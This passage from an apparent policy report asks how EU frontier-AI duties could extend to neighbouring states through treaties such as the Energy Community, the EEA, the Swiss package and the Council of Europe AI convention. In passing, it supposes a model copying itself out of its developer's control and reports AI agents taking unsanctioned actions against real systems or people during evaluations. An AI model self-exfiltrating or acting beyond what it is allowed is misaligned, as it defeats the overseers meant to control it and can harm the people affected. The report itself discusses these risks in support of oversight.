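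The Act reaches further for AI systems, because it also covers foreign companies that provide or use a system whose output is used in the EU. This clause is mainly meant to stop European companies from sending regulated work abroad and taking back the results. If a bank in Zagreb pays a firm in Sarajevo to score its loan applicants by AI, the Sarajevo firm will have to follow the rules for high-risk systems once those apply. But the clause mentions only systems, not models, so on its wording the developer of the model behind the Sarajevo firm's software does not take on the frontier duties just because the bank uses the scores.

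The Act therefore leaves out models that companies train and use only outside the EU, including those a developer keeps for its own staff. Such a model could still help someone attack a European power grid, or it could copy itself out of the company's control.

Without a treaty, the Commission also cannot send inspectors into buildings in neighbouring states. It can demand remote access to a model that runs in a Serbian data centre, because the demand goes to the provider. If the provider refuses, no Serbian court or police officer has to help. The Commission can still fine the company and order the model off the EU market, but this is a serious threat only to a company with large European sales. A treaty could give a local authority the right to enter the data centre.

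How much AI rules protect neighbouring states depends on whether companies build one product for the whole world. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views in the literature. One is that companies can easily limit AI compliance to one market. The EU's data protection law made companies rebuild how they stored and handled data, which left them little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI company, by contrast, can offer the same trained model everywhere and give full documentation only to European customers. The other view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and that, because customising a model for each market is expensive, the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

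Each view is right about different frontier duties. A company that removes a dangerous capability will probably remove it for everyone, so Serbia gets the safer model too. But the company sends its documents and incident reports to the AI Office, which has no obligation to share them with the Serbian government.

Spillover also fails when a company doesn't release a model in the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called unpredictable regulation. A company can then sell a model in a neighbouring country without anyone having evaluated it under European rules.

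### Switzerland's choice

Switzerland considered copying the AI Act and decided against it. The federal communications office gave the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, three options: keep relying on sectoral laws, ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, or ratify it and also adopt rules like the EU's. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose the second. It plans to write the convention into Swiss law, mostly by changing sectoral laws, and to limit general rules to matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It asked for a draft for public consultation by the end of 2026.

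This leaves Switzerland with very little on frontier models. Schwab and colleagues searched its laws, guidance and strategies and found nothing on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation or serious incident reporting, and no definition of general-purpose AI. The choice has some justification, because Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU must follow the AI Act anyway, and Swiss users get the same spillover as Serbian ones.

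Switzerland is also negotiating a new relationship with the EU, on terms that come closest to a treaty community without a surveillance body. After Swiss voters rejected the EEA in 1992, governments negotiated separate agreements on subjects such as free movement, trade and transport (Le News, *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal*, 2026). These agreements have no dependable way of keeping up with EU law. In May 2021 Switzerland walked out of talks on a framework to fix this. The EU had already said it would not update the agreement on technical standards for medical devices without that framework, and Swiss device makers lost their easy access to the EU market the same day.

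Under the new package, known as Bilaterals III, joint committees would add new EU laws to the agreements on market access. Switzerland could refuse a law, and its parliament and voters would keep their usual rights to reject one. If a committee could not settle a dispute, either side could take it to an arbitration panel with equal numbers of members from each side. The panel would decide the case, but it would ask the EU's Court of Justice to interpret any EU law on which the decision depended. If the losing side did not comply, the other could take countermeasures under that agreement or another internal market agreement, and the panel could judge whether they were proportionate.

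| | Energy Community | EEA | Swiss package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the non-member refuse a new law? | Not if a majority of the Contracting Parties votes for it | Yes, but the EU can suspend part of the agreement | Yes, but the EU can take countermeasures |
| Who watches compliance? | A Secretariat in Vienna | ESA | Each side, on its own territory |
| Who decides disputes? | Ministers | The EFTA Court, for cases that ESA brings | An arbitration panel |

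The middle row matters most for AI. Even on state aid, where the EU wanted firmer control, a Swiss body would supervise. Federal, cantonal and municipal authorities would report new aid in land transport and electricity to it above certain thresholds, according to Le News. Self-supervision works tolerably well when a breach hurts someone who will complain, such as an Austrian haulier who loses business to a subsidised Swiss rival. Hardly anyone is likely to complain about missing AI incident reports, so although the EU could win an arbitration case over them, it would first have to find out that they were missing.

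The package doesn't include the AI Act. The part now before parliament updates agreements including those on land and air transport, free movement of people and technical barriers to trade, according to Südostschweiz's *Nationalrat will neue Verträge mit EU im Detail beraten*. The two sides might one day apply the agreement on technical barriers to AI built into machines or medical devices, but that would bring in product rules rather than obligations for frontier AI.

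### Where the Swiss package stands

Negotiators finished most of their work in December 2024. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, sent the package to parliament on 13 March 2026, as it announced in *Federal Council adopts the ‘Stabilisation and further development of Swiss–EU relations’ package* (2026). The Council of States, the upper house, backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026). By 1 October the chamber had spent about 24 hours on the details and finished its first reading of everything except the electricity agreement, which it planned to take up in December.

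The main dispute is over what majority the referendum should require. The Federal Council wanted to require only a nationwide majority. *Swiss Senate wants people and cantons to vote on EU deal* (Swissinfo, 2026) reports that the upper house also wants a majority of the cantons. One committee of the National Council, the lower house, took the same view in November (Meier, 2026, *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für Bilaterale III*), but another disagreed (Le News, 2026, *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote*). The choice could decide the outcome, since in 1992 EEA membership lost the popular vote by less than a percentage point but a large majority of cantons rejected it.

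On 7 December 2026 the National Council voted 120 to 70, with five abstentions, to take up the package in detail, Südostschweiz reports. The right-wing Swiss People's Party opposed this and calls the package a "submission treaty". The package is still a draft, and voters may yet reject it.

Parliament could also create the grounds for the first dispute before the package takes effect. The upper house voted to bar EU citizens who are unemployed or on social assistance from applying for a new permanent residence status. The Federal Council replied that a blanket exclusion of welfare recipients would breach the agreement on free movement.

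The Swiss Federal Council proposes three measures to help members of parliament who worry about adopting law they did not write: a directive on how parliament takes part at every stage, publication in Switzerland of the public EU documents that matter for shaping new law, and a monitoring report once per four-year legislative period.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The AI convention that Switzerland chose has reached more of the EU's neighbours than any other AI treaty. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024 after negotiations among its 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. It opened for signature in Vilnius that September. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. They include Switzerland,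 Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and seven of the Energy Community's nine Contracting Parties (all except Serbia and Kosovo). Albania signed most recently, on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026).

Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the last of these (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). At least four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three Council of Europe members, since the EU is not one. If they had all done so in December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

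The convention's rules bind public authorities and companies acting for them. For other private companies, which include nearly every frontier developer, Article 3 lets each party choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" to the same end. Parties have chosen differently, according to their declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU will apply the obligations to companies through the AI Act. Norway will also apply them to companies, but its declaration doesn't name a law. Ukraine has chosen other measures without specifying them. The convention therefore restates duties that companies already have under EU law, but a neighbour can sign it without giving its own companies any of those duties.

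Article 16 of the convention comes closest to the frontier duties. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. A conference of the parties will discuss how well the convention works, and governments must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention has no court and no body that can open a case. It also exempts national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

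Schwab and colleagues conclude that the convention places no obligation on its parties that is specific to general-purpose AI. It defines AI systems in general terms taken from the OECD, and it mentions neither loss of human control over AI nor AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Article 16 also covers AI systems in general rather than the capabilities of the most advanced models. The conclusion seems right, but it is narrower than it may sound, because a general-purpose chatbot is still an AI system. A government could therefore use Article 16 as the basis for a law on frontier models, though the convention doesn't require one.

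### What twenty jurisdictions have adopted on their own

The same study also tests whether governments have created frontier AI duties without a treaty. It covers 19 countries and the EU, which it calls "AI middle-powers" because they influence AI policy but host no frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance. They used the same eight-step test to decide whether each document concerned general-purpose AI. They recorded every provision in the qualifying documents on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting uses and watching for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each country.

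The study found 101 relevant documents, 42 of which define general-purpose AI or something close to it. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding. Two of those six, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, which seems inconsistent with its own account of the Korean law.

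Ninety of the 136 evaluation provisions provide for self-assessment, and 30 allow for assessment by an independent third party. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on systemic risk require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority. Only ten of the twenty jurisdictions have any provision on serious incidents, not counting the EU law that also applies in France and Germany.

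Voluntary copying has not spread the part of the AI Act that matters for frontier safety. Other governments have borrowed the Act's category of high-risk systems, which depends on what people use a system for, but none has adopted its category for general-purpose models by name. Only the EU and South Korea use a capability threshold, such as training compute, to decide which models a law covers. In Chile, one expert said the government's latest text followed the AI Act closely, but neither of the two Chilean experts consulted expected the bill to advance in its present form. Governments that copy EU rules voluntarily choose the ones that suit them, and those with few or no developers at home have little use for a chapter on frontier models. Including that chapter in a treaty's annex would at least bring it up for discussion.

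Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies that develop them. It checks for dangerous capabilities and for how much the models would help someone do harm. In July 2026 the institute reported 19 cases, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. This is better information than most regulators have. But the institute has no statutory mandate, so it can test only the models that companies choose to submit and can't make the companies change anything. Smaller neighbours would struggle to get even this much, since developers have more reason to cooperate with Britain than with a country like Montenegro.

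The researchers acknowledge that the EU was bound to score well because they built their four subjects partly from the AI Act. They chose the countries for variety, not as a representative sample, and counted what texts require without checking what regulators do. One interviewee said companies in Japan understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a low share of binding law may understate the pressure on them. The sample includes none of the Energy Community's Contracting Parties, and its only European countries outside the EU are Switzerland and Britain.

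### Controls on chips

American export controls can apply to data centres abroad without the host country adopting any rules of its own. The United States claims authority over advanced AI chips even after they leave its territory, because they depend on American technology, and it can require a licence for particular uses. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting overseas access to chips they could not import.

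A data centre in Iceland now needs the US government's permission to rent a large cluster of these chips to a Chinese company, regardless of Icelandic law and whether or not the EEA ever adopts the AI Act. The AI Act puts no such duty on data centres, so in this respect the American rule goes further than a treaty community based on current EU law would.

The rule is meant to limit China's access to computing power, and it does little for the safety of the country that hosts the data centre. It doesn't apply to an American company training a dangerous model on the same Icelandic cluster. Nor does it require anyone to evaluate a model or report an incident, and whatever an operator discloses in a licence application goes to the US government, which has no duty to share it with Iceland.

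A government can also withdraw a unilateral rule as quickly as it imposed it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for chip exports. Norway was among the close allies that could buy freely, while Switzerland, Iceland and some EU members, including Poland, faced limits. In May, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The countries concerned had no vote on either decision. Any party can leave the Energy Community too, but it must give six months' notice.

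### What the candidates for EU membership have drafted

Ukraine, Moldova and most of the Western Balkan states are candidates for EU membership, and Kosovo has applied. A state must apply the AI Act by the time it joins, unless it negotiates a transition period, so these governments have a reason to prepare that a country not seeking membership, such as Chile, doesn't have. So far they have mostly written strategies and guidance.

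Ukraine has explained its approach most fully. Its digital ministry proposed two stages in a roadmap of October 2023 and a white paper of June 2024. Companies would first get voluntary tools, such as codes of conduct, a method for assessing a system's effect on human rights, and a sandbox for testing products under a regulator's supervision. A law modelled on the AI Act would follow once companies had had time to adapt. A group of Ukrainian technology companies signed a voluntary code in December 2024. The plan excludes defence, as the AI Act does, and because Ukraine is at war, this exempts much of its most advanced AI.

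Serbia adopted ethical guidelines for AI in 2023 and set up a working group in 2024 to draft a law. In January 2025 its government approved an AI strategy up to 2030. Moldova's economy ministry published a white paper on AI and data governance in 2024. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister presented Diella, an AI system, as the minister who would oversee public procurement. Albania signed the Council of Europe's convention nine months later.

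| State | Signed the Council of Europe's convention |
|---|---|
| Moldova | 5 September 2024 |
| Montenegro | 5 November 2024 |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 9 December 2025 |
| North Macedonia | 8 May 2026 |
| Albania | 15 June 2026 |
| Serbia | Not by 23 October 2026 |
| Kosovo | Not a Council of Europe member |

Signing this convention seems to have little to do with readiness to adopt EU law. Bosnia and Herzegovina has signed despite coming last in the Energy Community's 2025 scores, while Serbia, which led the way on the Community's electricity package, has not. Signing requires very little of a government before ratification.

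None of the Ukrainian, Serbian or Moldovan documents places a binding duty on companies that develop frontier models. When these governments write AI laws, the frontier chapter will be the hardest to copy because they would have to replace the Commission as enforcer, as in Norway. Ukraine or Serbia could appoint its own regulator, but the Commission would take over when the country joined the EU. Leaving the chapter out would be easier, but the country would then have no frontier duties of its own until it joined.

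## Why non-members comply with EU law, and when they do not

Governments outside the EU have accepted thousands of EU laws that they could not vote on. Some apply nearly all of them, while others go years without applying them. How a treaty distributes power might explain part of the difference. The Swiss column below covers the package now before parliament, which has no compliance record yet.

| | Energy Community | EEA | Common Aviation Area | Switzerland (draft package) |
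|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes adding an EU law? | The European Commission | Both sides, in the Joint Committee | The Commission drafts the new list | Both sides, in joint committees |
| Who votes on adding it? | The Contracting Parties, by majority | The EU and the three states, by consensus | All parties, normally unanimously | Both sides must agree; Swiss parliament and voters can refuse |
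| Who supervises? | The Secretariat | ESA | EASA for safety; the EU for overall progress | Each side, on its own territory |
| Who judges? | Ministers | The EFTA Court | The Joint Committee, then the EU's Court of Justice | An arbitration panel |
| Strongest sanction | Loss of voting and other rights, which ministers have imposed on Bosnia | Suspension of part of the Agreement, which has never taken effect | Limits on an airline's flights to the EU | Proportionate countermeasures |
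| Time from EU adoption to binding force | 3 months for gas storage; 30 to 42 months for the main electricity laws, plus time for national laws | Under 5 months for a lorry emissions act; about 25 months for crypto-assets; over 7 years and counting for electricity market rules | No regular timetable; the committee had met four times by October 2025 | None yet |

The Energy Community has the easiest procedure for adding a law and one of the weakest for enforcing it. Its average implementation score was 53% in 2025, according to Balkan Green Energy News. In the EEA, any of the three EFTA states can hold up a new law, but once it is accepted, a surveillance body and a court deal with breaches. These states have a long backlog of laws to accept, but only about 1% of the directives they have accepted are overdue for implementation.

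That average is up from about 43% in Balkan Green Energy News' *Energy Community report calls on Member States to finish reforms* (2018), although the Secretariat has since changed its method and the list of laws has grown. A single new package can change the figures a lot. The average electricity score fell by 27.4 points to 43% when the deadline for the electricity package passed, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Energy Community's EU integration pace steady but CBAM looms*.

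Compliance covers several steps. *EU rules beyond EU borders* (Lavenex and Schimmelfennig, 2009) separates three: rule selection (a government accepts an EU rule in an international agreement), rule adoption (it writes the rule into national law) and rule application (officials and companies act on it). A state can stall at any of them. Norway has stalled at selection for electricity market rules, Bosnia at adoption for gas rules, and Serbia at application for rules on cross-border power lines. A theory that explains one of these failures may not explain the others.

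### Rewards, credibility and domestic cost

The best-known explanation treats compliance as a bargain. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) describes an external incentives model, in which the EU offers a reward on condition that a government adopts its rules, and the government accepts if the reward outweighs the drawbacks. Rewards work better when they are large and will arrive soon. Clear conditions also help, because a government that doesn't know what the EU requires will put off acting or do the wrong thing.

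For the EU's conditions to be credible, governments must believe that it will withhold the reward if they don't comply and grant it if they do. The EU's strength makes the threat easier to believe than the promise. When the two political scientists wrote, the EU accounted for almost 75% of the Western Balkans' trade, while the region supplied about 1% of EU imports. Because the EU depended so little on trade with these countries, it could easily refuse them membership, but they could also doubt that it would ever let them in.

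Complying with EU law can lose a government votes, require it to pay for new staff, and provoke opposition from "veto players", people or institutions with the power to block a reform. Leaders usually mind the political consequences most, such as losing control over judges or state companies.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier tested the model by reviewing other researchers' studies. The central and eastern European states that joined in 2004 and 2007 had a large, credible reward in EU membership and a moderate burden of compliance, and they complied. The Western Balkan states were also offered membership, but the offer was less credible and the burden was greater, and they complied less. North Macedonia adopted many EU rules after applying for membership in 2004, but slowed down after Greece blocked the start of its accession talks over the country's name. Croatia, by contrast, cooperated with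 the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal when the EU made the start of Croatia's accession talks depend on the arrest of a general.

From 2008 to 2015 the Commission sent most of the new EU members fewer reasoned opinions a year than most of the old ones, with Poland the main exception. This counts against the model, under which a state's compliance should slip once it has joined and has its reward. The two researchers call this record "puzzling" and cite evidence that new members did better if they had built specialised offices for applying EU law before they joined. If that is right, a reward can have a lasting effect when a government uses the waiting period to train people.

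The model fits aviation well, since the EU granted its most valuable reward before the first assessment. It also helps explain why the EEA is slow to accept new laws, because the EU's threat to suspend part of the Agreement is not credible.

The EU's carbon levy on imported power may have encouraged some non-members to comply with EU electricity law. Serbia, Moldova and Ukraine completed their electricity laws between 2025 and April 2026, as the levy came into force and the July 2026 deadline for requesting market coupling in 2028 approached. But the Energy Community Secretariat was pursuing breach cases over the same laws, so the levy may not be the only reason they acted.

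Montenegro is harder to explain because it is probably closer to membership than any other Contracting Party, yet its energy score in 2025 was 53%, exactly average. Moldova, a candidate only since 2022, scored 74%. Montenegro has been negotiating since 2012, and Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, said in October 2026 that it could realistically sign an accession treaty by summer 2027 if it finished its reforms and settled its disputes with Croatia, according to European Western Balkans' *Kos* (2026). A government close to joining may concentrate on whatever the EU treats as decisive, such as the courts, and leave energy for later. It could easily do the same with frontier AI duties.

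Others think larger rewards would not help. European Student Think Tank's *De jure compliance, de facto resistance* (2026), a policy brief on Serbia, Montenegro and Ukraine, argues that leaders pass the laws the EU asks for while keeping control of the institutions that apply them. This argument is closer to the incentives model than the brief suggests, since losing power is one of the model's reasons for not complying. But it adds a useful warning that if the EU rewards countries just for passing a law, it will get a law that exists only on paper. The brief recommends that the EU reward measurable results instead. For incident reporting, that would mean checking whether reports arrive and what the authority does with them.

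### Networks of regulators

The political scientist Sandra Lavenex puts more weight on specialists. Her paper *The power of functionalist extension* describes the EU as a loose collection of policy fields, each with its own ways of spreading rules abroad. Energy regulators or aviation inspectors from neighbouring countries learn the rules in working groups with their EU counterparts and take them home, and diplomats may hardly be involved.

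Lavenex and Schimmelfennig distinguish networks, in which formally equal members have to persuade one another, from hierarchy, in which binding law comes with monitoring and sanctions. EU rules can also spread through the market, when foreign companies follow them to keep their European customers.

The largest quantitative study they discuss, by Christoph Knill and Jale Tosun, followed environmental policy in 32 European states from 1980 to 2006 and found that hierarchy had been the most effective way to spread EU rules. Knill and Tosun measured hierarchy by how binding and precise the rules were, so the result is better evidence for strong legal institutions than for raw EU power. Countries can also copy one another's environmental standards more easily than they can copy a duty to test a secret model.

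Networks had some effect where the EU did not offer membership. Tina Freyburg and colleagues studied asylum, competition and environmental policy in Moldova, Morocco and Ukraine. They found that governments adopted EU provisions on democratic decision-making in these fields, particularly when the EU rules were legally precise and matched international norms. But officials often didn't apply what their parliaments had adopted. Lavenex and Schimmelfennig conclude that the studies they collected could not rule out any of the main explanations: institutions, power and domestic politics.

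The aviation column shows that networks are useful but limited. Kosovo's aviation regulator could adopt EASA's inspection rules but could not change the labour law that held the country back. Only the people in a network learn from it, and they need some authority at home. A report covered by Balkan Green Energy News attributes part of the gap between energy law and practice to regulators and competition authorities that lack strength and independence.

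The aviation arrangement also weakens the case that hierarchy alone secures compliance, because it gives EU institutions the most direct authority of the four and still has poor results. The EEA does much better, but its members are also richer, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of its court from the effect of wealth.

### Why states accept energy rules they did not write

Candidates for EU membership must eventually adopt EU energy law, but some states joined the Energy Community with no prospect of becoming members. In *Enlarging the EU's internal energy market*, Prange-Gstöhl (2009) suggests three reasons. A government may want to show that it could be a good EU member, it may want to depend less on a powerful neighbour, or it may expect common rules to increase trade. The first two have little to do with energy markets, which helps explain why a state might join eagerly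 and then apply the rules slowly.

Ukraine is the clearest example of the second motive, though its government did not always share it. In November 2013 President Viktor Yanukovych turned down an association agreement with the EU. Russia had offered to buy $15 billion of Ukrainian bonds and to cut the price of gas. Yanukovych had also threatened several times to leave the Energy Community, but Ukraine stayed. In *Exporting the Internal Market*, Buschle (2014) thinks that some aspects of membership were attractive enough to keep Ukraine in, and that such treaties work when they also serve the non-members' vital interests. Buschle was deputy director of the Energy Community's Secretariat, so he may have been inclined to see membership as attractive. Protesters also drove Yanukovych from power in February 2014, so Buschle's account can't show whether he would eventually have carried out his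 threat.

*EU Accession Conditionality and Compliance with the Energy Community Treaty* (*European Foreign Affairs Review*, 2022) tests the link directly by comparing Ukraine, which was not yet a candidate for EU membership, with Serbia, which was. Ukraine had done better at opening up its energy sector, according to the Energy Community Secretariat's 2021 report. The rules were burdensome for both countries, so the article explains the difference by the EU's bargaining power. That power had grown in Ukraine as relations with Moscow broke down, and shrunk in Serbia, where Russia had a large presence in the energy sector.

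The ranking had changed by the Energy Community's 2023 report, which named Serbia the top performer, ahead of Montenegro and Ukraine. This does not refute the article, because Ukraine was at war by then and the Secretariat had regrouped its indicators, but it shows the risk of building a theory on one year's scores for two countries. The article's broader point, that a rival power can undercut the EU's offer, remains plausible. A neighbour could more easily refuse European inspections if it could get chips or models from China or the United States without accepting them.

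Wetzel's *Flexible Integration und Compliance* instead traces some of the Energy Community's compliance problems to weaknesses in its institutional design. The lapse of sanctions against Bosnia supports that view, although North Macedonia complied under the same procedure.

### Market access, membership and money

The cases look different when market access, the prospect of membership, and money or technical help are considered separately, though studies often group them together as "incentives".

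| Case | Market access | Prospect of membership | Money or technical help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA EFTA states, laws already incorporated | Large and already in use | Not part of the agreement | They pay rather than receive | About 1% of directives overdue |
| Norway, electricity market rules | Little to gain, since it already trades power | Not part of the agreement | None | On hold until after the 2029 election |
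| Moldova, energy | Coupling with the EU market after it complies | Candidate | Yes | 74%, the highest score |
| Bosnia, energy | Coupling with the EU market after it complies | Candidate | Yes | 26%, the lowest score |
| Western Balkans, aviation | Most valuable rights granted in advance | Yes | EASA training projects | All six still in the first phase in 2025 |
| Switzerland since 2021 | EU withdrew easy access for medical devices | Not sought | None | New package negotiated but not ratified |

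In this table, governments comply well when they value market access that they might lose or have yet to gain. Where market access failed to produce compliance, the EU had usually given it away already or had little more to offer. Bosnia is the exception, because all three rewards were available but its own governments did not agree with each other.

The prospect of EU membership was neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance. Norway has applied most single-market law without that prospect, and Bosnia has applied little of the energy law despite having it. Membership is a very large reward, but it depends on many conditions and on the consent of every EU government, so applying a single energy law makes little difference to when a country joins.

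Money helps most when a government wants to comply but cannot afford to. The Energy Community links its goals to two EU funds, the growth plan for the Western Balkans and the Ukraine Facility, which release money as governments carry out agreed reforms. This is closer to paying for results than a general grant would be. The effects of technical help can also outlast the payments, as the record of the newer EU members suggests.

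The EU now wants to offer candidate countries parts of its market before they join. The aviation agreement was an early version of this idea. The Centre for European Reform (2025) argues that early entry to the energy market would benefit both sides, since a larger market can draw on more power stations and cope better with disruption. *The climate benefits of Western Balkans' gradual integration* (The New Union Post, 2026) quotes a researcher at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, who said gradual integration would give "some extra impetus" to reform and help reduce emissions.

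### Rules without a vote

People who have to obey a law should have a say in making it, through representatives they can vote out. However well these rewards work, they may lead a democracy to give up that say. Norwegians obey EU product rules but elect nobody to the European Parliament, and their ministers have no vote in the Council. Lavenex, in *Concentric circles of flexible ‘EUropean’ integration*, calls states in this position "quasi-member states", which follow much of EU law but have only a limited place in the bodies that make it.

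The votes in the first table don't remove the problem, because they only decide whether to add a law that the EU has already written. The argument is particularly sharp in Switzerland because citizens there are used to deciding such matters themselves. In *Bilaterale III*, Heimann (2026) asks whether the new treaties will save the bilateral path or end direct democracy.

Defenders usually point first to consultation. Norwegian experts may know more about offshore drilling or fish farming than anyone in Brussels, so their comments can improve a law, but consulting them doesn't make the lawmakers answerable to Norwegians.

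Non-member states chose to sign these treaties and can leave them, which gives their consent some meaning. But leaving is a poor way to object to one bad law. If Norway left the EEA, which it could do with twelve months' notice, it would lose secure access to its main market.

A better argument for a treaty is that without one, Norwegian exporters would still have to follow EU rules, but Norway would have no committee in which to ask for changes and no share in a court that interprets them. Buschle adds that a treaty with several non-members lets small states form alliances and makes it easier to justify independent institutions, whereas the EU tends to dominate a partnership with a single country. These arguments are weaker for companies that sell only at home, because without the treaty they could follow national rules.

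Defenders can argue that candidate countries lack a vote only temporarily. That argument was more convincing in 2003, when EU leaders in Thessaloniki confirmed that the Western Balkan states could join, than it is now, because only Croatia has joined since.

The objection is also practical, because governments may resist rules they consider illegitimate. Lavenex and Schimmelfennig describe a study of foreign and security policy in Morocco, Ukraine, Georgia and Russia, in which governments chose EU rules only when they saw the rules as legitimate and the EU had power over their countries. But giving non-members more say does not necessarily mean they adopt rules faster, as the EEA's backlog shows.

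On balance, the right to refuse a particular law is a stronger democratic safeguard than consultation or the right to leave, even with the delays it causes. The frontier AI duties should be easier to accept than most EU law because they fall on a handful of large companies. An order to withdraw a model would be harder to accept because it would affect everyone who relied on that model.

### What a bloc could offer for frontier AI duties

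A state with no frontier developer could adopt these duties with almost no political difficulty. The incentives model therefore predicts that such states would sign readily and then do little, because they would have no incentive to hire evaluators or check incident reports. A useful reward would have to pay for that work and be something the bloc could withhold. Five possible rewards are worth considering. Parts of several already exist, but none appears to depend on whether a neighbouring state applies the frontier duties.

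**Shared computing facilities** are the most developed. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, already includes Norway, Iceland, Serbia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. In October 2025 it chose Moldova, Serbia and North Macedonia among the hosts of "AI Factory Antennas", which give local researchers and companies remote access to its AI supercomputers. The EU would find it hard to attach new conditions to this access, and might repeat its mistake in aviation if it based a treaty on that access. Priority access to future machines would be a better offer, because universities and start-ups would notice if their government lost it.

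The EU has little control over **access to models**, because private developers own the leading models and already sell many of them in neighbouring countries. The EU could ask developers to let a neighbour's cyber-defence agency test a powerful model before its general release, but it appears to have no such programme for neighbours. Cutting off ordinary users to punish their government for missing a reporting deadline would be unfair, and developers would have little reason to agree.

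**Chip supply** is a powerful reward, but the United States largely controls it through export licences. A bloc that included the United States could offer easier licensing to states that reported large training runs, which the EU could not promise alone.

**Evaluation expertise** exists in Britain's AI Security Institute, in the AI Office and in the international network of AI safety institutes that the EU and nine countries founded in November 2024. None of those nine is an EEA EFTA state or a member of the Energy Community. Joint tests and staff exchanges would build skills that stay in the receiving country, as EASA's projects try to do in aviation. The EU should probably offer this expertise from the start rather than make it conditional on compliance, because withholding it from a state that is falling behind would leave that state even less able to comply.

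**A seat in supervisory bodies** has precedents in the EU agencies that the EEA EFTA states take part in. Lavenex (2015) finds that foreign regulators' rights in such agencies depend mostly on the needs of each sector and only loosely on the EU's wider foreign policy. By that logic, a country with large data centres would have a stronger claim to a seat than one that was only friendly to the EU. The AI Act gives voting seats on its Board only to EU members, though the Board can invite other authorities when a subject concerns them. The EU would give up little by granting neighbours a permanent seat without a vote, and they would get earlier warning of new rules and risks. Taking the seat away would probably work best as a sanction on a regulator that used the information every week.

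## What a treaty on compute, evaluation and incident reporting would need

No published proposal appears to use the Energy Community or the EEA as a model for frontier AI. Governments and researchers have proposed other kinds of AI agreement, and a treaty community could borrow some clauses from those proposals. Its drafters would have to base the rest on how existing treaty communities have worked.

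### Proposals so far

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint appeal. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls for mandatory testing before companies release a model, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. The signatories also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders of Norway, Iceland and Moldova signed, so the idea has support in both of the main treaty communities. The United States and China did not take part (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight*, 2026).

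On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. But the declaration has no penalties, and it commits the signatories only to "exploring" whether a shared mechanism for incident reports would help. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). On 1 December, the Belarusian news site Хартия'97 relayed a Politico report that EU ministers had called for a global agreement to control AI development (*В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ*, 2026).

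Researchers have gone further than governments and drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge, ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The EU requires notification only at 10^25, ten times the level at which the draft bans training. The draft aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, while the AI Act supervises companies that continue developing AI. A more modest treaty could still use the draft's clauses on inspections, disputes and technical updates.

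*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the plan most similar to a treaty community. Countries would regulate frontier AI at home, and an International AI Agency would harmonise their rules and monitor compliance. A second agreement would let only compliant countries import the most advanced chips. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites existing bodies that already check national regulation, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. Under both designs, an international body would monitor states, as the Energy Community's Secretariat does. But a new agency's members would first have to agree on rules, whereas a treaty community starts with a bloc's existing law.

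### The three duties side by side

A treaty on the frontier AI duties could divide the work like this:

| | Training compute | Model evaluation | Serious incidents |
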